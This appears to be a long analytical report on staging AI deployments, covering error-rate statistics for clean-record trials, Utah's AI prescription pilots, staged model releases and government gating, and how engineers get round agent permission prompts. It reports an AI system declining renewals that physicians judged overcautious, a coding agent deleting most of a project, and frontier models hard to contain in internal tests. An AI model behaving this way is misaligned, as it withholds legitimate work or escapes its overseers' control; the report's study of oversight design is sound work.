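Suppose physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. If the system gets a fraction p of prescriptions wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

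(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred cases without an error therefore rule out an error rate above about 3 per cent, but a system that harms one patient in fifty could still produce that result.

| Clean cases in a row | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
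| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

Rare harms are likely to go unnoticed in the first stage. If one patient in a thousand has a serious reaction that the system should have foreseen, a stage with 100 patients has only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one such case. Some reactions also take weeks to appear, so a stage needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of cases. Otherwise, if 100 people enrolled in two days, physicians could approve all their prescriptions before anyone knew how the treatments had worked.

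The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If she notices 60 per cent, a clean record rules out only error rates above about 5 per cent. If she notices only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the limit rises to about 22 per cent. She has far more reason to be careful than those testers had, but she sees the system's recommendation before giving her own opinion. Nolla could get better evidence by having her choose a treatment first and then comparing her choice with the system's.

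A company also has to decide what counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4 per cent, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement would be under 2 per cent. A rule that required perfect agreement would therefore probably stop a system even if most disagreements were matters of preference. The threshold should distinguish a physician who would have preferred another cream from one who thinks the patient should not use the recommended one.

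Checking only a sample, as in the third stage, slows the detection of errors. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician reads 20 at random. She has a 19 per cent chance each week of reading a wrong one, so she would take about five weeks on average to find the first. By then, around ten patients would have received the wrong treatment. That delay may be acceptable for a face cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

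### Applying this to the coding agent

In their earlier request to correct invoices, the engineers proposed a rollout in one region for two weeks, then everywhere. The calculation shows that this trial would prove little. Engineers made 31 such corrections last month, so if the company has four equal regions, the trial would cover about four. Four corrections without an error would rule out only error rates above 53 per cent.

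When an action is this rare, limiting the agent's autonomy makes more sense than limiting where it works. The agent could correct invoices in every region from the start, as long as somebody checks each one before the customer gets it. The engineers can also replay old cases on the test database, since they already know the right totals for those cases.

| Stage | Scope | Condition for moving on | Way back |
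|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 300 past corrections on the test database | No wrong totals | None needed |
| Every correction checked | All regions, with each invoice held until billing has checked it | 30 corrections and one month-end without a wrong total | Restore the old total |
| Sample checked | All regions, with billing checking one invoice in five | None, because this is the last stage | Return to checking every correction after one wrong bill or a change of model |

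The 300 rehearsals rule out an error rate above 1 per cent on invoices like the old ones. The 30 live corrections are too few to measure a rate, but they may reveal something missing from the test database, such as the six o'clock emails. The agent moves to the next stage only if the billing manager approves it.

### Utah's slower pilot

Utah had already tried staged release in a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot started in January 2026, and the state has described its conditions more clearly than published accounts describe Nolla's. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) explained that a physician had to approve every renewal in the first phase, and that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety in that phase before the second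 could begin.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. In its letter, the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but said it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The board had the most medical knowledge but only an advisory role, so it could not stop the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI policy office later set up a joint working group with the board.

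In the results Doctronic published from its first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the system. Unlike the two-person rule, it counted a renewal as appropriate if just one physician approved it. When the first physician questioned a renewal, a second could still approve it, but apparently nobody rechecked the renewals the first had approved. All the reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

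The system declined to renew the other 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who need their medicine, but the five months of results describe the system before any such change. If Doctronic makes it more permissive, physicians should go back to checking every renewal until they have enough cases from the new version.

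The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gave a cautious assessment after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had also scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases, so it had no robust evidence of them and couldn't yet say whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

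### How AI laboratories have staged releases

In Utah, physicians become less involved as evidence accumulates. AI laboratories more often keep the model much the same and let more people use it.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first published a version about a twelfth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the previous version.

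That comparison was useful because it measured how much risk the next step would add. But anyone could download each version and keep it, so OpenAI could not take back a release. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access later, so a mistaken step does less harm.

In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, with selected partners instead of the public, The Information reported. The partners took part in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Claw Times, a news aggregator relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, the White House opposed giving more organisations access, citing the cybersecurity risk and a worry that extra demand would interfere with the government's own use. Test results could ease the concern about cybersecurity but not the one about demand, which would require more computing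 capacity.

By June, the public could use a later model, Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Partners' experience with Mythos Preview may have informed that release, but Fable 5 was a different product, so its launch is not evidence that Mythos Preview had passed a test for general use.

OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after the government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had started with trusted partners at the government's request and would continue testing during the preview. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

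OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the US Department of Commerce approved it, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. Noqta, a technology news site, reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further safety tests and met OpenAI's engineers before the release.

| Release | Who got access first | What came before wider access |
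|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Everyone, but only to the smallest version | No strong evidence of misuse, and little gain in credibility from the last step |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Selected partners | Anthropic opened later models to the public instead |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | About 20 companies approved by the government | Further government testing and approval by the Commerce Department |

The 13-day preview could have exposed faults that appear in ordinary work, but it could reveal little about deliberate misuse. If none of the 20 companies misused the model, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a misuse rate above 14 per cent of companies. These were also partners that OpenAI already trusted and the government had approved. After a wider release, one criminal among a million users could still do great harm. Tests by experts who try to misuse the model provide better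 evidence about that danger than ordinary use by any number of well-behaved customers.

### Government access before release

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request to OpenAI was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its wider release (Fortune, 2026).

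The order creates no compulsory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new law from Congress authorising it. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic disputed the ban but took the models offline. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), they returned on 1 July. After seeing this, a company had good reason to treat the next request as an instruction, even if it was formally voluntary.

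The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics with different politics object to this secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing because companies can hardly dispute a decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based," as PYMNTS reported.

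Whether a laboratory knows the threshold affects whether friction makes people think. A laboratory that knows the threshold can look for weaknesses and fix them before it applies, while one that doesn't has more to gain from good relations with officials. The government has a reason to keep its test questions secret, because a laboratory could train a model to pass them. But it could still publish which dangers it tests for, what result counts as too dangerous, and how to appeal.

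Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted such a gate in principle. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes him as arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In June, Anthropic faced the power to block without that protection.

### Limits on capability itself

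Another proposal would base the stages on how capable models are rather than on who may use them. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

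The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word or word fragment that actually comes next, its perplexity over N of them is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is useful because a laboratory can calculate it with little computation and track it over time on the same text.

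Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This could produce a much better agent without improving its text prediction much.

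Perplexity also doesn't measure permissions. The coding agent has the same perplexity whether it can write only to the test database or to every production table. An agreed limit on capability might slow the arrival of more dangerous agents, but a company would still need to grant access in stages to the agents it already has.

### Stages that turn into a countdown

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper on the Doctronic pilot, expected physicians' initial checks to soon give way to one of the first large deployments of autonomous AI in medicine. The worry is that people who have announced a third stage will find a way to reach it. Once they have recruited users and promised results, stopping looks like failure, and they don't have to explain continuing. GPT-5.6 reached the public a couple of weeks after its preview began, about when Altman had hoped.

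Doctronic's progress so far counts against the prediction. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal. The state may have been waiting for better evidence, but the pilot may simply have had too few patients. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the planned size of the first phase as 250 patients, and Fierce Healthcare describes the early sample as small. Similarly, GPT-5.6 may have been released on time because the tests found nothing serious.

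A company can make an agent less likely to advance just because time has passed by having its wider permission expire unless a manager renews it. A busy manager then leaves the agent where it is, whereas she would let it advance if the next stage began automatically unless somebody objected. Utah's agreement with Nolla applies this kind of expiry to the pilot as a whole, since the relief ends after twelve months. The company should also write down which results would send the agent back a stage, and do so before the first case, when nobody has a result to defend.

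### Competitors who do not wait

Staging may achieve little if somebody else releases the same capability first. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could let Chinese rivals win. OpenAI objected to making the government's process permanent because the process keeps the best tools from users and developers.

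The objection is strongest for a long delay that produces no information. A laboratory that is months ahead of its rivals loses little by waiting 13 days, and it may learn enough to avoid a withdrawal that would set it back further. Shared rules also help, because a laboratory does not fall behind rivals that must follow the same rules. Altman and Brockman's plan relies on this, though it would not bind a laboratory that refused to join.

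Most companies deciding about their own agents are in an easier position. A rival's use of an invoicing agent doesn't make it urgent for this company to stop checking its own. If billing staff take five minutes to check each of 31 corrections, a month in the second stage requires less than three hours of their time.

### Early users who are unlike later ones

The results of a stage show how the capability works for the people and tasks in that stage. Nolla's first patients are adults with mild or moderate acne who are willing to pay $4.99 for a subscription and trust an app with photographs of their faces. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes the programme will eventually take patients as young as 13. Results from adults would only weakly support that step, because teenagers may respond to treatment or describe their symptoms differently.

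Even a varied group can contain too few people of one kind to show how often the system fails them. If five of the first 100 patients have very dark skin and the system treats all five correctly, that rules out only error rates above 45 per cent for such patients, which the overall figure of 3 per cent would not reveal.

A trial can miss failures that appear only at a larger scale. Summer Yue's instruction to her agent worked on a small trial inbox but failed on her much larger real one. Testing it on more small inboxes would not have revealed the problem.

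A company can answer much of the objection by choosing cases for what they might reveal. It can include the largest accounts and the oddest invoices in the rehearsals, recruit enough patients from each important group, and report each group's results separately. When it wants to serve a new group, it should go back to checking every case, but only for that group. This takes time, but the patients it already serves don't have to wait.

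### Use inside the laboratory

The releases above all give access to people outside the laboratory, but a model can do harm before then, because its developers may already use it to write code, run experiments and operate internal systems. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

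Keeping the most capable models internal would protect the public from direct misuse but leave those agents working among the laboratory's own code and credentials. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The federal framework may not help, because it offers the government access before a wider release, and a model kept internal has no wider release.

Internal use is the best place to start, because the laboratory can watch the model closely and switch it off, provided that the laboratory treats internal use as a stage. That means it limits access, measures the results and gives somebody the power to refuse to continue. OpenAI already runs its coding agent inside a sandbox for its own staff, which shows that ordinary permission controls can work there. But the person with the power to refuse has to be independent of the team that wants the model's help, and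 outsiders can't easily verify that independence.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, therefore wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and greater visibility into internal deployments. Reporting would give other laboratories a reason to tighten a stage before they had the same accident, though it would not prevent the first one. The coding agent's owners face a smaller version of the problem. If the engineers who build it run each new version under their own accounts, the agent reaches production before the first stage begins.

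## Workarounds and unapproved deployments

Running an agent under an engineer's own account is only one way around a gate. People respond in four main ways when a gate takes more effort than they want to give, and each response leaves the company with a different record.

| Response | What the engineer does | What the company can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Allows each request as it comes | Every request and answer, though the answers involved little thought |
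| Blanket permission | Approves once for all later commands of a kind | The saved rule, if somebody collects the settings |
| Gate switched off | Starts the agent with no approval prompts | The setting, and whatever the agent logs |
| Unapproved agent | Uses an agent the company doesn't know about | Perhaps only actions under the engineer's own name |

Experiments have directly measured approval fatigue, which causes people to approve requests without reading them. The best evidence on blanket permissions and disabled gates comes from software settings. The best evidence on unapproved agents comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell products to address the problem.

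### Asking once for everything

In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five per cent had allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97 per cent of users with a rule had a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

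UpGuard (2026), a security company, found the same habit in data that Anthropic did not select. It analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Some 14.5 per cent of the files let the agent run any Python program, 14.4 per cent let it run any JavaScript program and 2.6 per cent let it open its own shell, though these groups may overlap. More than a fifth let the agent delete files without asking, and only 1.1 per cent contained any rule that denied an action.

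UpGuard reported lower percentages than Anthropic, but it published them in January, when fewer users had written rules. It also counted files rather than users, and a user with ten projects may have a broad rule in only one. Most developers keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than others, or may have been working on hobby projects where a mistake would do little harm.

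The rules may be broad partly because of what the software offers. The rule that Claude Code offers to save has to cover similar but not identical commands, and UpGuard notes that it can allow a command with any arguments. A user who accepts may have wanted a narrower rule that Claude Code did not offer.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, offers narrower rules. OpenCode looks up each command in a dictionary of about 130 entries that specifies how many words identify the action. For "git", the number is two, so a user who chooses "always allow" when the agent saves a change with "git commit" gets a rule for "git commit" rather than all git commands. But by default, OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder without asking.

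Anthropic's auto mode ignores the broadest rules that let commands run without a prompt, but it leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An administrator who turned auto mode off to get more human review could therefore get less for users with these rules, because the commands the rules cover would run without a prompt or an automated reviewer.

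### Switching the gate off

By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either turned off all permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to use because it groups people who silenced the prompt for one command, such as running tests, with people who never see a prompt.

Anthropic also reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. This is a clearer sign of people disabling the gate, but the figure counts sessions, not people. If a tenth of users always turned prompts off and each started three times as many sessions as other users, that tenth would account for a quarter of all sessions.

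These figures don't show what the agents could reach. Turning prompts off carries little risk on a machine that holds only made-up customer data, but on a laptop with a production password it could lead to the loss of the company's records. The figures also support Anthropic's case for replacing prompts. They are still better evidence of behaviour than a survey would be, because they come from settings and usage rather than people's memories.

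Some people turn off permission prompts despite understanding the danger. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison describes getting enormous value from agents with as few restrictions as possible while being deeply concerned about the risks. A room of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered when he told them to always skip the prompts, but not when he told them to never skip them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports about agents damaging files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and drawn mostly from the issue pages of software projects. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection to clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

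The 80 reports that involved automatic approval make up 28 per cent of the total, close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. This similarity does not rule out that turning prompts off adds risk. The reports cover 13 agents over two years, and nobody knows how many sessions on those agents used automatic approval. Many people who lose a file also never report it.

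Some agents run commands in a sandbox and ask to rerun them outside it whenever one fails. Repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely, which researchers blame on overly rigid policies as well as careless users. They built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds every file change until the user reviews the whole batch, and asks in advance only about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Fewer interruptions remove one reason to disable safeguards, but a user could still accept the final batch without reading it. YoloFS also cannot hold back an email or a change to a remote database.

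Anthropic says that Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue "was pushing engineers toward bypassing permissions checks entirely". The interviews in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describe milder pressure. One Gusto engineer had seen permission prompts slow his team down, and another wanted the speed of working without them but not the exposure. Neither interview describes engineers turning the checks off.

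At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated having to approve permission prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to let them skip the prompts. An engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a substitute in which a small model would approve the routine 90 per cent of actions and send the sensitive ones to a person. He abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode.

Zhou still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and one of the Gusto engineers checks every action by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be unusually careful. But they show that some people who generally reject friction will accept it where they can see the danger.

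### The compliance budget

Security researchers had a theory for this before coding agents existed. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, for themselves and for the organisation. Employees comply up to a threshold, after which compliance drops, so the researchers advise organisations to use this limited willingness where it matters most.

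Suppose an engineer will put up with an hour of approval work a week. If the company requires a five-minute form for each of 12 harmless requests to read test data, those forms use up the hour, and she is more likely to look for a shortcut when she then needs production access. If the company grants the 12 requests automatically, she still has an hour for the one that could do damage. On this theory, an approval requirement for a harmless action can make the requirement for a dangerous one less effective, and a company that studied each requirement separately would miss this effect.

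The evidence for the theory is thin given how much this argument relies on it. It comes from interviews in which seventeen people explained their own behaviour. The interviews could not measure anyone's threshold or test whether removing one burden made people comply better with another. Beautement and colleagues also say that organisations can influence where employees perceive the threshold to be, so it isn't fixed. "Budget" is a useful metaphor for the total burden on staff, but a company can't calculate how much is left.

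### Shadow security

In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found that many employees who lost patience with the security rules and broke them were trying to protect the company in their own way. The paper calls their home-made arrangements “shadow security”.

All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 38 said that slow IT support or slow access set-up sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts because they needed access immediately. One described a new team member who got his own access after roughly four months, when he was about to leave.

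These counts probably understate how common the behaviour was, because the interviewers did not ask participants whether they had broken rules. However, the participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The interviews are therefore good evidence that slow access can cause workarounds, but they do not reliably show how often this happens.

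Kirlappos and colleagues describe line managers as complicit, because they too valued productivity more than the official rules. Twenty-nine employees said their managers authorised access, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training.

People who devise their own safeguards may protect against only the dangers they think of. Suppose an engineer runs the coding agent under her own account but backs up the invoice table first. The backup is a sensible precaution against wrong totals, but it doesn't stop the agent from using her permissions to read customers' addresses and send them to a stranger. The company can't correct her mistake because it doesn't know about the arrangement.

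### Tracing the survey figures

When the company doesn't know about the agent itself, it is a shadow deployment. Published figures on how common these deployments are vary widely, partly because most of the figures measure something else.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of office workers have used unapproved AI tools. BlackFog, a security company, puts the figure at 49 per cent, according to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Dynamic Business cites a finding by Gartner, a research and advisory company, that 88 per cent of employees with company AI also use personal AI tools for work. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29 per cent of employees have used unsanctioned agents. Reco, which sells AI security software, found that 80 per cent of AI tools run without oversight, according to Muncaster's *Four in Five AI Tools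 Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (2026).

| Figure | Source of the answers or data | What it measures | What the company behind it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 52% | 492 office workers in seven countries, March 2026 | Ever using an AI tool without explicit approval | Access management, including for agents |
| BlackFog, 49% | 2,000 employees of larger UK and US companies | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | Security software |
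| Gartner, 88% | Part of a survey of 12,004 employees and managers, early 2026 | Using personal AI tools for work, which the employer may allow | Research and advice |
| Microsoft, 29% | 1,725 data security leaders, summer 2025 | Apparently their estimate of employees' use of unapproved agents | A system for managing agents |
| Reco, 80% | Records from Reco's own platform | Share of AI tools, not of people | Security software for AI |

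Okta's question covers anyone who has ever used an unapproved AI tool, including someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email. Only 24 per cent said they use such tools regularly. The survey included only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so the result doesn't apply to employees in general.

Microsoft's figure is the only one in the table that refers specifically to agents. A Microsoft press article says that 29 per cent of employees "report using" unsanctioned agents, so readers could easily conclude that employees had admitted it. The survey behind the figure asked people in charge of data security, not the employees themselves. Microsoft's published report on the survey, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), doesn't contain the 29 per cent figure. It does include similar estimates, such as the share of employees using personal credentials for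 AI, which it attributes to security decision-makers.

Reco's figure has a different weakness. It counts each browser extension or connector that gives agents access to data once, however many people use it. Suppose 900 employees each use the same two approved tools, while five people use each of eight unapproved ones. Eighty per cent of the tools would be unapproved, but they would account for only about 2 per cent of use. Muncaster's headline keeps Reco's "four in five", but Cawley's (2026) title, *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*, makes the result sound larger.

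*How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) cites a survey by the computing company Nutanix in which 87 per cent of executives believed that shadow AI creates business risk. This figure measures concern, which executives can have without having found any unapproved agents.

These figures show that people often use AI without approval, but they don't measure how many unapproved agents can change a company's records, which is the danger that gates are meant to control.

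### Does slow approval drive people away?

Thomson Reuters says lengthy government approval cycles help explain shadow AI, because employees can start using free tools immediately. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much slow approval matters compared with convenience, missing tools and pressure to use AI.

Okta asked people why they used unapproved tools, and they could evidently give more than one reason.

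| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| It is easier to use their own accounts | 80% |
| Their team already uses the tool and considers it normal | 78% |
| Approval is too slow or difficult | 57% |
| The approved tools don't meet their needs | 49% |
| They didn't know they needed approval | 6% |

More than half of the workers who used unapproved tools blamed the approval process. But at least 37 per cent must have cited both slow approval and the ease of using their own accounts, and we can't tell from the survey which reason mattered more. The two may even be the same reason, since using an account that already works is easier partly because approval takes weeks. Even if a faster process persuaded everyone who complained about approval to stop using unapproved tools, the 43 per cent who gave only other reasons would remain, or about 22 per cent of all the workers surveyed.

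Slow approval seems unlikely to be the main reason several groups use unapproved AI. Gartner's 88 per cent already had an approved tool and used personal ones to save time. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey by the security news site Cybernews in which 93 per cent of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. Senior people can probably get approval faster than anyone else in the company.

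SC Media (2026) reports that, in Reco's records, organisations had authorised 79 per cent of their cloud applications, but 80 per cent of AI tools were ungoverned. If slow approval were the only reason people bypassed the process, they should have bypassed it for ordinary applications too. But AI tools may face slower reviews than other software, and many are new, free or easy to install, so this comparison doesn't show why people bypass approval for them.

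An earlier Reco study found heavy unapproved use even at small companies, where it involved 27 per cent of the workforce. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises* quotes Reco's explanation that employees there experiment freely because no bureaucratic process stops them. This is evidence that unapproved use persists without an approval process. It is weaker evidence about why people evade a process, since a company with no way to approve tools will have many unapproved ones by definition.

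Some employees have no approved AI tools to use. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees reported in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 52 per cent said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. According to TechIntelPro, BlackFog found that 63 per cent of employees considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. Fortune (2025) reported research that found only 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at over 90 per cent regularly used personal AI tools for work.

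Pressure to deliver also seems to matter. In BlackFog's survey, 60 per cent of respondents would accept the security risks of unapproved tools to work faster or meet a deadline. MarketingProfs reports that 57 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews survey said their manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. Employees whose managers approve may not think of this as evasion.

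Organisations also relax their own controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70 per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The people responsible for the controls made these decisions, so a faster approval process for employees would not have prevented them.

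The BBC's *Why employees smuggle AI into work* describes an engineer who has several reasons for using an unapproved tool. His company provides GitHub Copilot, but he prefers Cursor and uses it without authorisation. He says this is easier than risking a lengthy approvals process, and adds that he is too lazy and well paid to claim the expense. A faster approvals process might end his unauthorised use, but so might a better approved tool or an easier expense claim.

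Slow approval therefore drives some unapproved use. The interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues are the most convincing evidence, because employees described specific delays and what they did about them. No survey above compared otherwise similar teams with fast and slow approval, so it remains unproven that slow approval is the main cause.

### A fast approved route

If delay is part of the problem, the obvious remedy is a faster official route. Okta, which sells products for this purpose, recommends making the secure path the easiest one. The company with the coding agent could give any engineer an approved agent within an hour, with its own account and a week's access to the test database. This would fit the open tier, and a reviewer would still handle requests for production access.

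People will still avoid the approval route if their own accounts are easier to use or their preferred agent isn't on the list. If managers measure only the time to approval, reviewers can meet the target by asking fewer questions, and engineers may start to describe dangerous requests as routine.

Temporary arrangements can outlast their purpose too. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations postpone limits on a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow by restricting the agent later. The fast route should grant narrow access that expires, so that engineers have to justify any more before the agent becomes hard to do without.

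### An inventory of agents

A company can't review an agent it doesn't know about. Microsoft recommends that companies keep a central registry of all their agents, including unapproved ones they discover. It also says leaders should know who owns each agent, what systems and data it uses, and how it behaves. The coding agent's entry would include the responsible engineer, the agent's database permissions and when each permission ends.

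The inventory will miss agents that run under engineers' own accounts. Executives can easily overestimate how much they see. In Okta's survey, 90 per cent of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools, although 52 per cent of the workers had used one without approval. In the survey reported by Zorz, 84 per cent of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes.

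Records also go out of date. Nineteen employees in the 2014 interviews worried that access was poorly maintained, and one knew of five or six people who still had a password after leaving the business or changing jobs. An agent can also keep running after its owner leaves. If nobody takes it over, the company should suspend it, because nobody will notice when its task ends or its behaviour changes.

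Even a complete inventory of agents helps only if somebody uses it to remove permissions. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that among security chiefs who were fully confident they knew where their agents were, about 80 per cent were still highly concerned about excessive access.

### Amnesty

Staff are unlikely to report their own unapproved agents if they expect punishment, so a company can offer an amnesty, promising not to discipline anyone who reports an agent by a certain date. The 2014 interviews offer indirect support for this idea. During recruitment, the head of information security at the company studied assured employees that nobody would identify them or follow up their answers, and many then talked openly about breaking the rules. There appears to be no published trial of an amnesty for unapproved AI agents.

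An amnesty can fail if the company shuts down every agent that people report, because their colleagues will learn to keep quiet. It can also fail if the company doesn't respond to reports. Eight of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed felt that the security concerns they had raised went unnoticed. The company should answer each report quickly with a decision to approve the agent, narrow its access or replace it with something that does the same job.

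Regular amnesties can also encourage unapproved deployments, because engineers who expect one every spring can deploy an agent in summer and report it at the next amnesty. A single amnesty when the fast route opens avoids this, provided that it covers senior managers, who may have more to report than anyone else. An amnesty cannot undo harm, however. If an unapproved agent has sent customers' addresses to an outside service, the company may still have to tell the customers, even if it promised not to punish the engineer.

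### Blocking

The company can also make unapproved agents harder to use. Microsoft's checklist advises organisations to block unauthorised applications while offering secure alternatives. Blocking does not depend on anyone's patience or honesty, but a blocklist covers only the tools somebody has thought to include, and new ones appear constantly.

A block that stops legitimate work can cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In the 2014 study, 53 employees said security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had turned to unofficial practices in response. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that hard technical limits may prevent workarounds, but warn that these limits cause resentment and make staff more resistant to later demands.

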